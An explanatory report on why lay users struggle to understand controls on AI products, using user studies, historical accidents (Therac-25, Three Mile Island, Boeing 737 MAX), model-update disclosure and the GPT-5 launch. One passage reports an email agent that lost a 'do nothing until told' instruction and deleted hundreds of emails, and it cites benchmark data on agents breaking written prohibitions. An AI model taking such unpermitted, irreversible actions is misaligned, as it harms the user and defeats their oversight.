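# Interfaces to advanced AI for people without expertise, and the risk of controls they cannot understand

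## Lay users, controls and what makes a control intelligible

Most people who use advanced AI have no training in how it works. They use it through an interface made up of a text box, some menus, a settings page and, increasingly, requests for permission to act on their behalf. The main field that studies such interfaces is human-computer interaction, which examines how people use machines. One of its oldest concerns is that people can use a control and be wrong about what it does.

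Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, described nine controls to 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant rated four of them. One control, a switch called "Local-only Processing", determines whether the AI runs on the person's own device or on a company's servers, which matters a good deal to anyone confiding private worries. Some participants misunderstood the switch even though they had just read a one-sentence definition of it. One thought it let them continue the conversation on another device, another thought it made the chatbot faster, and a third thought it decided whether the AI could use "cloud-based knowledge".

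The switch also did the least of all nine controls to make people willing to use the chatbot, even though it offered strong privacy protection. Its odds of a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a plain button that deletes a conversation. Thirty-three participants expressed confusion about what the switch meant, but misunderstanding explains only part of the low rating, since some people who understood it worried that a chatbot cut off from the cloud would be less clever.

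Broadly, a control is anything that lets a user steer, limit, stop or reverse what an AI system does, including switches, menus and typed instructions.

### Two kinds of missing background

A lay user may lack knowledge of AI, of the subject at hand, or of both. A patient asking about a drug, a litigant without a lawyer and a founder who cannot code may know chatbots well but still be lay users in medicine, law or programming. The two gaps cause different mistakes. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of each from observations of 20 students using Microsoft's Copilot assistant inside a web browser.

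Many of the students wrongly believed that Copilot would give the same answer if asked the same question later, as long as its sources had not changed. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second answer can differ from the first even when nothing else has changed. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to ask twice, and assumes the first answer is the only one the system would give.

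The other mistake came from a participant who asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. Copilot listed some health risks and cited a page from a British health service trust. The page described "Sage and Thyme", a mnemonic for talking with people in distress, and had nothing to do with the herb. The participant noticed this only after the interviewer asked what the page was about, and still thought the risks were correct, judging by "how logical it is". Knowing more about language models would have helped a little by making the citation look less like proof, but it would not have helped the participant judge whether thyme causes bleeding.

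People with expertise in a subject can also misunderstand how an AI works. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) describes a user who believes that a coding assistant cannot read files listed in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave out. The belief is natural for a programmer, but it can lead to confidential data being sent to an outside company.

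### Mental models, modes and Norman's gulfs

All of these people were acting on a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves. According to Sanchez and colleagues, people build this model from using the system and from what they already know and expect. They rely on it to predict what the system will do next, and it can be useful even if it is incomplete. The most common mental model among the Copilot users was of a search engine that summarises its results. This is fairly close to the truth, because Copilot does run a web search and base its answers on what it finds. But the mental model came with troublesome habits. Participants trusted citations much as they would trust references in an academic paper, and many proposed to check Copilot's answers with the same search engines that they thought had supplied them.

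Users may overestimate or underestimate AI systems, and some have hardly any mental model of them. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) describes users who overestimate a system because it sounds fluent and give it vague problems, believing it will work out the missing goals. Users also underestimate systems and give only generic commands when the AI could have taken on a much more specific role. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants with and without technical backgrounds said they did not know how a chatbot's memory worked, and one was unsure whether it had any.

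Modes make it harder for users to keep an accurate mental model of a system. A mode is a state in which the same input has a different effect than it has in another state. A course page from Calvin University gives the example of Caps Lock, which makes the same key produce a different letter, as the typist finds out by looking at the screen. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* records the standard advice, which is to keep the system's state clearly visible. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist and pioneer of usability research, drew this advice in 1983 from studies of errors caused by modes.

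AI products have many modes. ChatGPT lets users switch between Chat, which holds conversations, and Work, which Notebookcheck describes as an agent for longer jobs. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, such as sending, buying or deleting. If a user asks for help tidying an inbox, Chat might give advice, while Work might delete emails. Some products also offer a "research mode" or a "creative mode", and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) criticises these for giving users little advance indication of what they change. A mode can also change without any action by the user. On ChatGPT's $200 plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who reaches the weekly limit for the strongest model is moved to an older one at medium effort.

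Norman also introduced the terms that most later work uses for the difficulties users face before and after an action. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, describes the gulf of execution as the gap between what a user intends and what the system lets the user do. Hansberry (2023), in *User Experience Design*, tells students that crossing this gulf means working out how something operates. The gulf of evaluation comes after the action, when the user has to work out what happened.

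The gulf of execution can be wide with agents. The first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) hesitated before sending a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response. Some wrote only the first step of their task, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a further "gulf of envisioning" between what a person wants from a language model and the prompt the person writes.

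### From request to result

Both gulfs fit into a cycle in which the user gives an input, the system acts on it and returns an output, and the user assesses that output before deciding what to do next. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, argue that AI keeps this cycle but changes what the user specifies. In older software the user picks an operation, such as deleting a word, whereas with AI the user describes an outcome and the system chooses the operations.

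They set an aim for each step. For specification alignment, at the input, the system should understand the request, and the user should learn what the system can do. For process alignment, the user should be able to steer the system while it works. For evaluation alignment, at the output, the user should be able to check the result. Specification alignment corresponds roughly to Norman's gulf of execution, and evaluation alignment to his gulf of evaluation. Process alignment relates to both, because seeing how the system reached a result also helps the user judge it.

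Their running example is the request "Write a TODO app". The request leaves almost everything open, so a good assistant first states what it is about to build, such as a JavaScript and HTML app in which users can add and delete items. It can then say which code libraries it will use, and finally run the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, so that the user sees it work.

For the founder who cannot code, the statement of what the app will do is useful, but the list of libraries probably means nothing. The test run shows that items appear and disappear, but not whether the program stores customers' data safely. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying an output from understanding it, and they expect novices to need more help than experts. They discuss a system by Liu and colleagues that lets users change code without reading it. The system generates code for spreadsheets,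 translates it into plain-language steps, lets the user edit the steps, and regenerates the code from the edited version.

Norman described gulfs that a good interface could close. Terry and colleagues argue that closing them may be impossible, even in theory, for a sufficiently advanced AI, because its abilities may be too broad to convey, its inner workings opaque even to specialists, and its output beyond the user's competence to judge. This is an argument rather than an empirical finding, but it seems right about understanding the whole system. Making controls intelligible is a more modest goal, since people operate many devices whose inner workings they could not explain.

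### Three tests of an intelligible control

A control is intelligible if the user can predict its effect before using it, tell what it covers and what it leaves out, and see afterwards whether it worked.

The tests of prediction and visible result follow from Norman's gulfs. Reach needs a separate test because people can understand what a control does and still misjudge where it applies. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues understood that a setting controlled the use of chats for training, but could not tell whether training meant "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Experienced users have the same problem. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents with coding agents. In 17 of them, a control existed but its coverage, or the part of the agent that enforced it, was not visible.

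A light switch passes all three tests, even for a person who knows nothing about wiring. A row of unlabelled switches in an unfamiliar house fails on reach, but only for a few seconds, because a visitor can try one and see which lamp comes on, and a wrong guess does no harm.

A "thinking effort" menu is harder to understand. ChatGPT's levels run from Instant to Pro, and Claude's from Low to Max. Users can predict that a higher setting will be slower and more thorough. According to a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raising effort makes the model think longer, use more tools and check more of its work. But the tutorial also warns that too much effort can lead the model to do more than the user asked or to abandon a correct answer. Users who naturally assume that a higher setting is better will therefore sometimes be wrong.

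The menu's options and defaults vary by model. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* explains that effort and thinking are separate settings, that the thinking toggle disappears on models that always think, and that a change applies from the next response. Anthropic's developer documentation lists the default effort level as high for most Claude models and medium for two.

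Users can see a timer and a summary of the model's reasoning, which show that it spent time but not whether the answer improved. Anthropic advises running a familiar task at the default effort level and again one level lower, then comparing the results. That is sensible for someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A patient comparing two explanations of a blood test mostly can't, even though people in that position most need to know whether the extra effort helped.

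The typed sentence "ask me before you delete anything" looks like the easiest of the three to understand, but an agent can lose such an instruction while it works. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who is director of alignment at Meta and so not a lay user, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. By her own account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of the conversation to save space, and the agent lost the instruction. It then deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

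The sentence does not let the user predict what the agent will do, because the model may read it and not follow it, whereas program code could block the deletion. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, written rules that forbade an action or capped a quantity failed in 20.8% of instances. The sentence also leaves unclear whether archiving or overwriting counts as deleting, and whether the rule still holds tomorrow. The worst problem may be that, as long as the agent deletes nothing, the user sees the same screen whether the instruction is in force or has vanished. Even Yue could not fully explain her case. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) quotes her saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and had perhaps missed one.

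### How present AI differs from older software

Some of this is ordinary bad design, which older programs also had. But four features of current AI make the tests harder to pass, even for a careful designer.

Users give the AI instructions as free text. Menus and icons in a graphical program show people what it can do, and designers call such cues affordances. A text box accepts any request, so it gives almost no hint of which ones will work. Users also type tasks and limits into the same box, so a safety rule looks like any other remark on the screen.

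The same control can produce different output each time it is used, so a user who tries it once and likes the result has learned less than it seems. Ziems and colleagues point to research showing that the usual chat design hides this variation by presenting one answer as though it were the only one.

As an AI product's abilities change, its controls change too, so a user's correct understanding of it could be out of date within two months through no fault of their own. In ChatGPT, the menu entry "Latest" now selects GPT-6.2 where that model is available, so a person who hasn't changed any settings may be using a different model than last month. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced the end of the separate Instant, Medium and High levels for voice conversations, which now use the same controls as text chat.

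Finally, agents act on things outside the conversation. Older software could also empty a mailbox, but only if the user chose that operation. An agent chooses operations itself to reach an outcome the user described, and the user may learn of them only afterwards. Terry and colleagues think a system can often act first and correct later, but when actions are costly, dangerous or impossible to undo, they want the user to confirm the system's interpretation beforehand. Learning by trial, which works well for the light switch, is risky here, and a rehearsal is only a partial substitute. Yue rehearsed on an inbox too small to trigger the compaction that later erased her instruction.

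## Three accidents in which operators could not understand their controls

Long before AI agents existed, unclear controls and displays misled the trained operators of far more dangerous machines. Three cases have unusually detailed records: the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Investigators worked out what the operators saw, believed and did next.

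### Therac-25: "Malfunction 54"

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or an electron beam. It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. No authority officially investigated the accidents, so the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which was pieced together from public documents.

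On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was entering an electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the slip, moved the cursor up and changed the "x" to "e". The screen showed "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause". According to the dose display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again and stopped with the same message.

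The patient was alone in a shielded room. The first burst felt to him like an electric shock, and the second came as he was getting up to find help. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months later.

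Given what she knew, pressing P was reasonable. A "suspend" stop required a complete reset, while a "pause" was supposed to be less serious, and the operator could clear it with one key up to five times. According to a US Food and Drug Administration memorandum reproduced in *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, the operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. A sheet on the side of the machine defined 54 as "dose input 2". A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that this meant a dose that was either too high or too low.

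Those two possibilities call for opposite responses, and the display indicated the wrong one. The radiation had probably overwhelmed the sensors that measured it, and the program gave no warning when that happened. Stops were also routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 stops attributed to underdoses on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she understood from her instruction that an overdose was virtually impossible.

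Of the three tests of an intelligible control, the controls most plainly failed that of visible result, since the display showed far too little radiation when the machine had delivered far too much. They also failed the test of prediction, because P continued the prescribed treatment on other days but this time repeated a fault the operator could not see. One part of the software had kept settings from her first entry, while another had positioned the machine's turntable to match her correction, and nothing checked that the two agreed. The screen showed electron mode, but the machine was only partly in it. The fault occurred only when someone edited quickly, so a practised operator could trigger it, but AECL's engineers at first could not.

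Still, the interface explains only part of what happened. Three weeks later the same operator treated another patient, made the same correction and saw the same code. This time the intercom worked, and she ran into the room when she heard the noise, but this patient also died. No message could have stopped the first burst, but a clear one in March might have led the hospital to take the machine out of service before April.

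Hardware could have stopped the Therac-25's beam when its software failed. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software bug, but it also had independent circuits that prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the bug only blew fuses on a Therac-20 when new students edited settings in unusual ways. In the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software for this protection. The company told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have caused a patient's burns. The Tyler physicist recalled AECL staff telling him that they knew of no overexposures, though Leveson and Turner think the company must have known of at least one.

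### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a malfunction at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused pressure to rise in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

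The President's Commission recorded that the plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year before the accident. The light showed the command sent to the valve, but operators needed to know the valve's actual position.

The operators thought the valve was shut. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and more than a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Closing a backup valve would have stopped the leak, but the operators saw no reason to do so. They also cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water, because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve, and they concluded that the system was becoming too full. It was actually losing water, and the reactor core was badly damaged.

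This is a failure of visible result, and arguably a worse one than having no display, because operators without a light might have looked elsewhere. A BTW Media retrospective lists other signs, such as unusually hot drain pipes and a filling sump. But operators had to notice these amid more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The President's Commission noted that the instruments showed pressure and temperature, but nothing directly showed that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. The operators had never been specifically trained in that danger.

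The commission did not accept other investigations' conclusion that operator error was the fundamental cause, though it agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It criticised their training and found the written procedures confusing. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling during a similar event. The engineer urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it did not. The industry had also concentrated on large pipe breaks, which equipment must handle automatically, and had paid less attention to small leaks, which leave time for people to make mistakes. Even so, the commissioners all thought that a few fairly cheap changes to the control room would have helped significantly.

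### Boeing 737 MAX: software missing from the manual

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training included information about MCAS, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee.

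Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with one sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake at liftoff, which normally warns of a stall. Alerts also showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose began to drop. The captain raised it with the trim switches on his control wheel, and a few seconds later the software pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read through it. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed over control. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

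The pilots could have used two cutout switches in the cockpit to disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer. There was already a procedure for doing this when the stabilizer keeps moving when it should not. A different crew had used the switches the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault. Their captain switched the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and switched it off for the rest of the flight.

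*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, helps explain why the remedy was hard to identify. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later, so the crew felt intermittent movement. The faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude alerts, which had their own checklists. When Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, it moved the stabilizer without any of these other warnings.

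The crew accidentally found another way to stop MCAS when they extended the flaps, because MCAS worked only with the flaps fully retracted. Almost two minutes later, they retracted the flaps again. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of this second retraction. Nobody had told the crew about MCAS, so they could not have known that the flaps mattered.

The pilots could not predict the actions of software they had never heard of. It was also unclear how far the effect of each control reached. The trim switches stopped one movement but did not prevent the next, while the cutout switches stopped the whole series. A cockpit indicator might have made the difference clearer, but Boeing rejected a light for MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

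Knowing the remedy was not always enough. In November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the symptoms in an emergency directive and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the switches also disconnected the electric trim that could have corrected it, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in cutout about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

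Many other things had gone wrong. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, a Florida repair firm had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, according to Malaysiakini's report on the Indonesian findings. The firm disagreed with the FAA's findings. A test at installation should have caught the error. The previous day's crew did not report that the control column had shaken or that they had used the cutout switches, and the first officer's training record showed earlier difficulty with manual flying. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed Boeing's management and weak oversight by the FAA.

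### Pilots who lose track of modes

Researchers had warned about this kind of confusion decades before. In the early 1990s, airline cockpits were gaining computers that could fly most of a route, with many modes for climbing, descending and holding speed. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had used the automation for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it.

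Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed an automatic throttle is still driving the engines towards full power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, it will move them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for. The pilots were only describing what they would do, and a few said later that they would have held the levers back by hand, so some might have coped in a real aircraft.

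Later in the flight the simulator cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display.

Older work on modes mostly concerned devices such as word processors, which changed state only when the user did something. Cockpit automation could also change mode when the aircraft reached a preset altitude or to protect it from an unsafe speed. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the selection also switched the automation into a descent with the engines at idle. Ten seconds before impact, the crew realised what had happened.

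Aviation researchers call such events automation surprises, meaning that the system does something its supervisor did not expect. Barshi says they are still a problem. This may be partly because pilots can work for years with a few familiar modes and never discover what they have misunderstood. One of the pilots in the simulator told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this."

### How far the comparison with AI goes

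These accidents show how a control can mislead people, but they provide little evidence of how often it will. They were investigated because they ended badly, and the Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first accident there. The fact that pilots and reactor operators could not understand their controls in these cases therefore does not establish that lay users of AI have no chance of understanding theirs.

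Training also had mixed effects. Lay users are at a disadvantage because they lack the pilots' knowledge of procedures. But the Tyler operator's practice made her fast enough to trigger the bug, and she had learned from months of harmless stops to carry on, when a nervous beginner might have called someone. In the simulator, experience made a major difference on only three tasks. So lay users will probably do worse than professionals with an equally confusing control, but perhaps by less than the difference in training suggests.

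The fixed nature of the older machines matters more for finding out what went wrong.

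## Telling users what a system can do and what has changed

Investigators could repeat a Therac-25's fault because the machine still ran the program that had harmed the patient. A chatbot, however, may have changed before anyone investigates a bad answer. It may also have changed since its users last learned what to expect from it, so giving them control includes telling them about changes.

People learn by experience when to rely on a system. Someone who has received fifty good summaries of insurance letters will probably stop checking them, which is reasonable as long as the same system writes the next one. After an update, the user keeps this habit, but their experience came from a different system and their expectations may now be wrong. Boeing put the Lion Air pilots in a similar position when it added MCAS and left it out of their manuals.

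### When experience goes out of date

Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher who studies medical AI, calls this problem update opacity. Under his definition, it occurs when experts cannot say why, in general, the current version of a model gives output *y* for input *x* when an earlier version gave a different output, *z*. Most discussions of opaque AI instead concern a single answer, such as why a program rejected a loan application.

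In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) extend the idea beyond experts and beyond the model itself. A new data source, a different cut-off for raising an alert or a redesigned screen also counts if it alters the output or what the output means to the user. They ask only that users understand what is different and can act on it sensibly, not that they can explain the change technically.

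Changes are harder to notice in a chatbot than in a program that classifies scans. The scan program normally gives the same result for the same scan, so a different result suggests that something has changed. A chatbot's answers vary anyway, so a patient who gets a different answer about a drug today cannot tell whether the product has changed or the same product has just worded its answer differently. To find out, the patient would have to ask the question many times before and after the update, which hardly anyone does.

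Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways in which users end up without the information they need. The information may not exist, because nobody logged the change or kept the old version for comparison. It may exist but be out of users' reach, for instance in technical files or scattered across departments. Or users may have it but be unable to use it, because it is too detailed, too abstract or too technical. A doctor in an emergency ward may have access to the update notes but no realistic chance of reading them.

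Lay users of chatbots probably run into the last problem most often. OpenAI publishes release notes for ChatGPT, but an entry about a new default model means little to someone who never knew which model they were using before.

### Reporting only the changes that matter

Companies have to keep updating their models, because a model that nobody maintains gradually becomes outdated. But telling every user about every change would not be useful. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose that a company disclose an update only when the system's behaviour differs enough from its earlier behaviour.

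The company first chooses a set of measurements that define what working properly means for this system, and takes them at launch and again after every update. Some changes are so large that the system no longer meets its requirements, and these call for reassessment or a return to the old version. The disclosure rule covers the smaller, permitted changes. If *m*(*t*₀) is the list of measurements at launch and *m*(*tᵢ*) the list after update *i*, the company discloses the update when

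Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

where Δ is a measure of distance and ε is the threshold. One simple distance is the sum of the differences between the individual measurements, ignoring their signs.

Their example is an imaginary hospital system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-examine. After eight months, new software on the hospital's scanners changes the images slightly, so the company retrains the model. Overall performance improves a little, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule would treat such an update.

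| Measurement | At launch | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases judged correctly | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Share of false alarms | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.14. With a threshold of 0.10, the company has to disclose the update, even though the system has become slightly more accurate. If the company had measured only accuracy and false alarms, the total would have been 0.02 and it would not have had to tell the doctors. The choice of measurements therefore matters at least as much as the threshold.

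Comparing each update with the launch version catches slow drift. Suppose four updates each raise the transfer share by 0.03. No single update comes near the 0.10 threshold, but the fourth brings the total to 0.12. However, once the system has passed the threshold, every later update triggers another notice, even if it changes almost nothing. And if the company reverses the changes, the distance falls to zero and the rule requires no notice, although the doctors may have just got used to the new behaviour. Measuring from the last version that users knew about would solve both problems and still catch the drift.

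Ferrario and Hatherley suggest showing doctors a banner inside the program they already use, with the date of the update and a sentence such as "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". One tap would open a comparison, and auditors would get a full technical log. Ferrario and Hatherley also imagine a junior doctor who, four days after the update, fails to transfer a patient who then deteriorates. The company can show that its system stayed within the permitted limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change.

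The proposal is a framework that still needs testing with real users, and it suits systems with one job. A general chatbot has thousands of uses. The same update might improve its answers about tax and worsen those about drug interactions, and the company may not know which a particular person depends on. Small random differences also add up across hundreds of measurements, so the company would have to raise the threshold, and a large change on one topic could then fall below it. Separate thresholds for sensitive topics such as medicines would probably work better than a single threshold for the total.

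### What AI companies disclose

A threshold helps only if companies disclose changes at all. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied undisclosed changes that materially affect how a deployed system behaves for its users. A new safety filter or a new rule for choosing between models can be a silent update even if the model stays the same.

The Silent Updates Scorecard rates nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The scorecard measures disclosure, so it does not count silent updates, and a low score does not show that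 a company has hidden anything.

Eight of the nine companies publish a changelog, but fewer than half describe changes in how an existing version behaves, and only two flag changes that affect safety. Seven also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses exactly which model version the chatbot uses at a given time.

Model names can also hide changes. Developers who requested "deepseek-chat" got a series of different models under that name over 19 months. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, so a careful developer could follow them. The "Latest" entry in ChatGPT's menu works in much the same way for ordinary users, though its name suggests that the model will change.

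None of the nine companies lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluation, although seven of them publish safety figures. For example, OpenAI's forty-page document on GPT-5 names the models that OpenAI tested, but not the dated versions that developers can request. Anthropic came closest by identifying the fixed version of Claude Opus 4.7 that it had tested, but outsiders still could not confirm that customers were getting that version.

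Linking test results more reliably to the version tested seems technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, gives each deployment a code computed from its contents, so a tester who notes the code can later check that the deployment hasn't changed. But six of the nine companies have contract terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses, which could discourage outsiders from running their own tests.

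Regulators, independent researchers and businesses that build products on these models need to be able to link reports and tests to a specific version of a model. A regulator reading a safety report has to know whether it describes the product on sale, and a hospital that buys a medical chatbot has to know whether its own tests still apply. Patients using that chatbot would gain almost nothing from seeing the version code themselves, much as airline passengers gain little from reading a certificate of airworthiness, but they benefit when someone competent checks it.

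When a system changes, lay users need to know whether the answers they rely on may differ, whether their settings and permissions still work as before, and whether they can return to the previous version. Whether users could return became important when OpenAI replaced its most familiar model.

### The launch of GPT-5

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The name covered several models and a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. According to OpenAI's document on GPT-5, the router considers the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". This spared users a confusing menu of model names, but it also meant ChatGPT could switch between a quick model and a slower, more careful one without any action from them.

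The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the router had been out of service for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had therefore seemed "way dumber". He promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Someone who got poor answers from GPT-5 on its first day could not have known whether the model was weak or the router had broken.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which had been the default model. Many people had built it into their work, and some had grown fond of it. After users protested, the company brought it back within days for paying subscribers.

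Reddit users reacted more negatively to GPT-5 than to any other OpenAI release studied by Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*. The paper used language models to classify the feelings expressed in 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025, and compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. Users complained about a forced upgrade, writing and coding routines that no longer worked, and the loss of a familiar companion. Sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mostly because the complaints subsided.

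People do not object to every new model. After Anthropic released Claude 4, negative posts fell by 10.5 points, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues link this to a coding tool that became widely available at the same time. DeepSeek's R1 had a worse reception than GPT-5, but largely because so many people wanted to use it and could not access it.

Reddit users are probably more technical than the general public, and these figures measure feelings, which may have little to do with whether people understood the change. The figures also cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effect of losing the old one. Still, the case shows a limit of disclosure. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 publicly, but knowing about the change did little for people whose work depended on GPT-4o until they could use it again. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition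 where possible. That costs money, and an old model may lack newer safety improvements, but even a few weeks of overlap would let people repeat a familiar task on both versions before switching.

### Names and demonstrations that promise too much

Many people who read a product's name never read its changelog. Tesla sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although cars with these features could not drive themselves. From May 2021 its marketing also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

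California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled in December 2025 that both names were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

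Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the word "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla went to court to overturn the ruling. In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, its lawyers argued that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

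Customers have found it harder to sue as a group. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla buyers in California bring class actions over self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling concerned whether the buyers could sue together, not whether Tesla's claims were true.

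The California ruling establishes the DMV's view of the names, but not how many drivers misunderstood them or drove less carefully as a result. Tesla's correction also seems rather weak for a lay driver, because "Full Self-Driving" and "Supervised" conflict and the driver has to work out which to believe. A name that described the driver's job would be clearer. Even accurate names can fail, as the "Local-only Processing" switch did.

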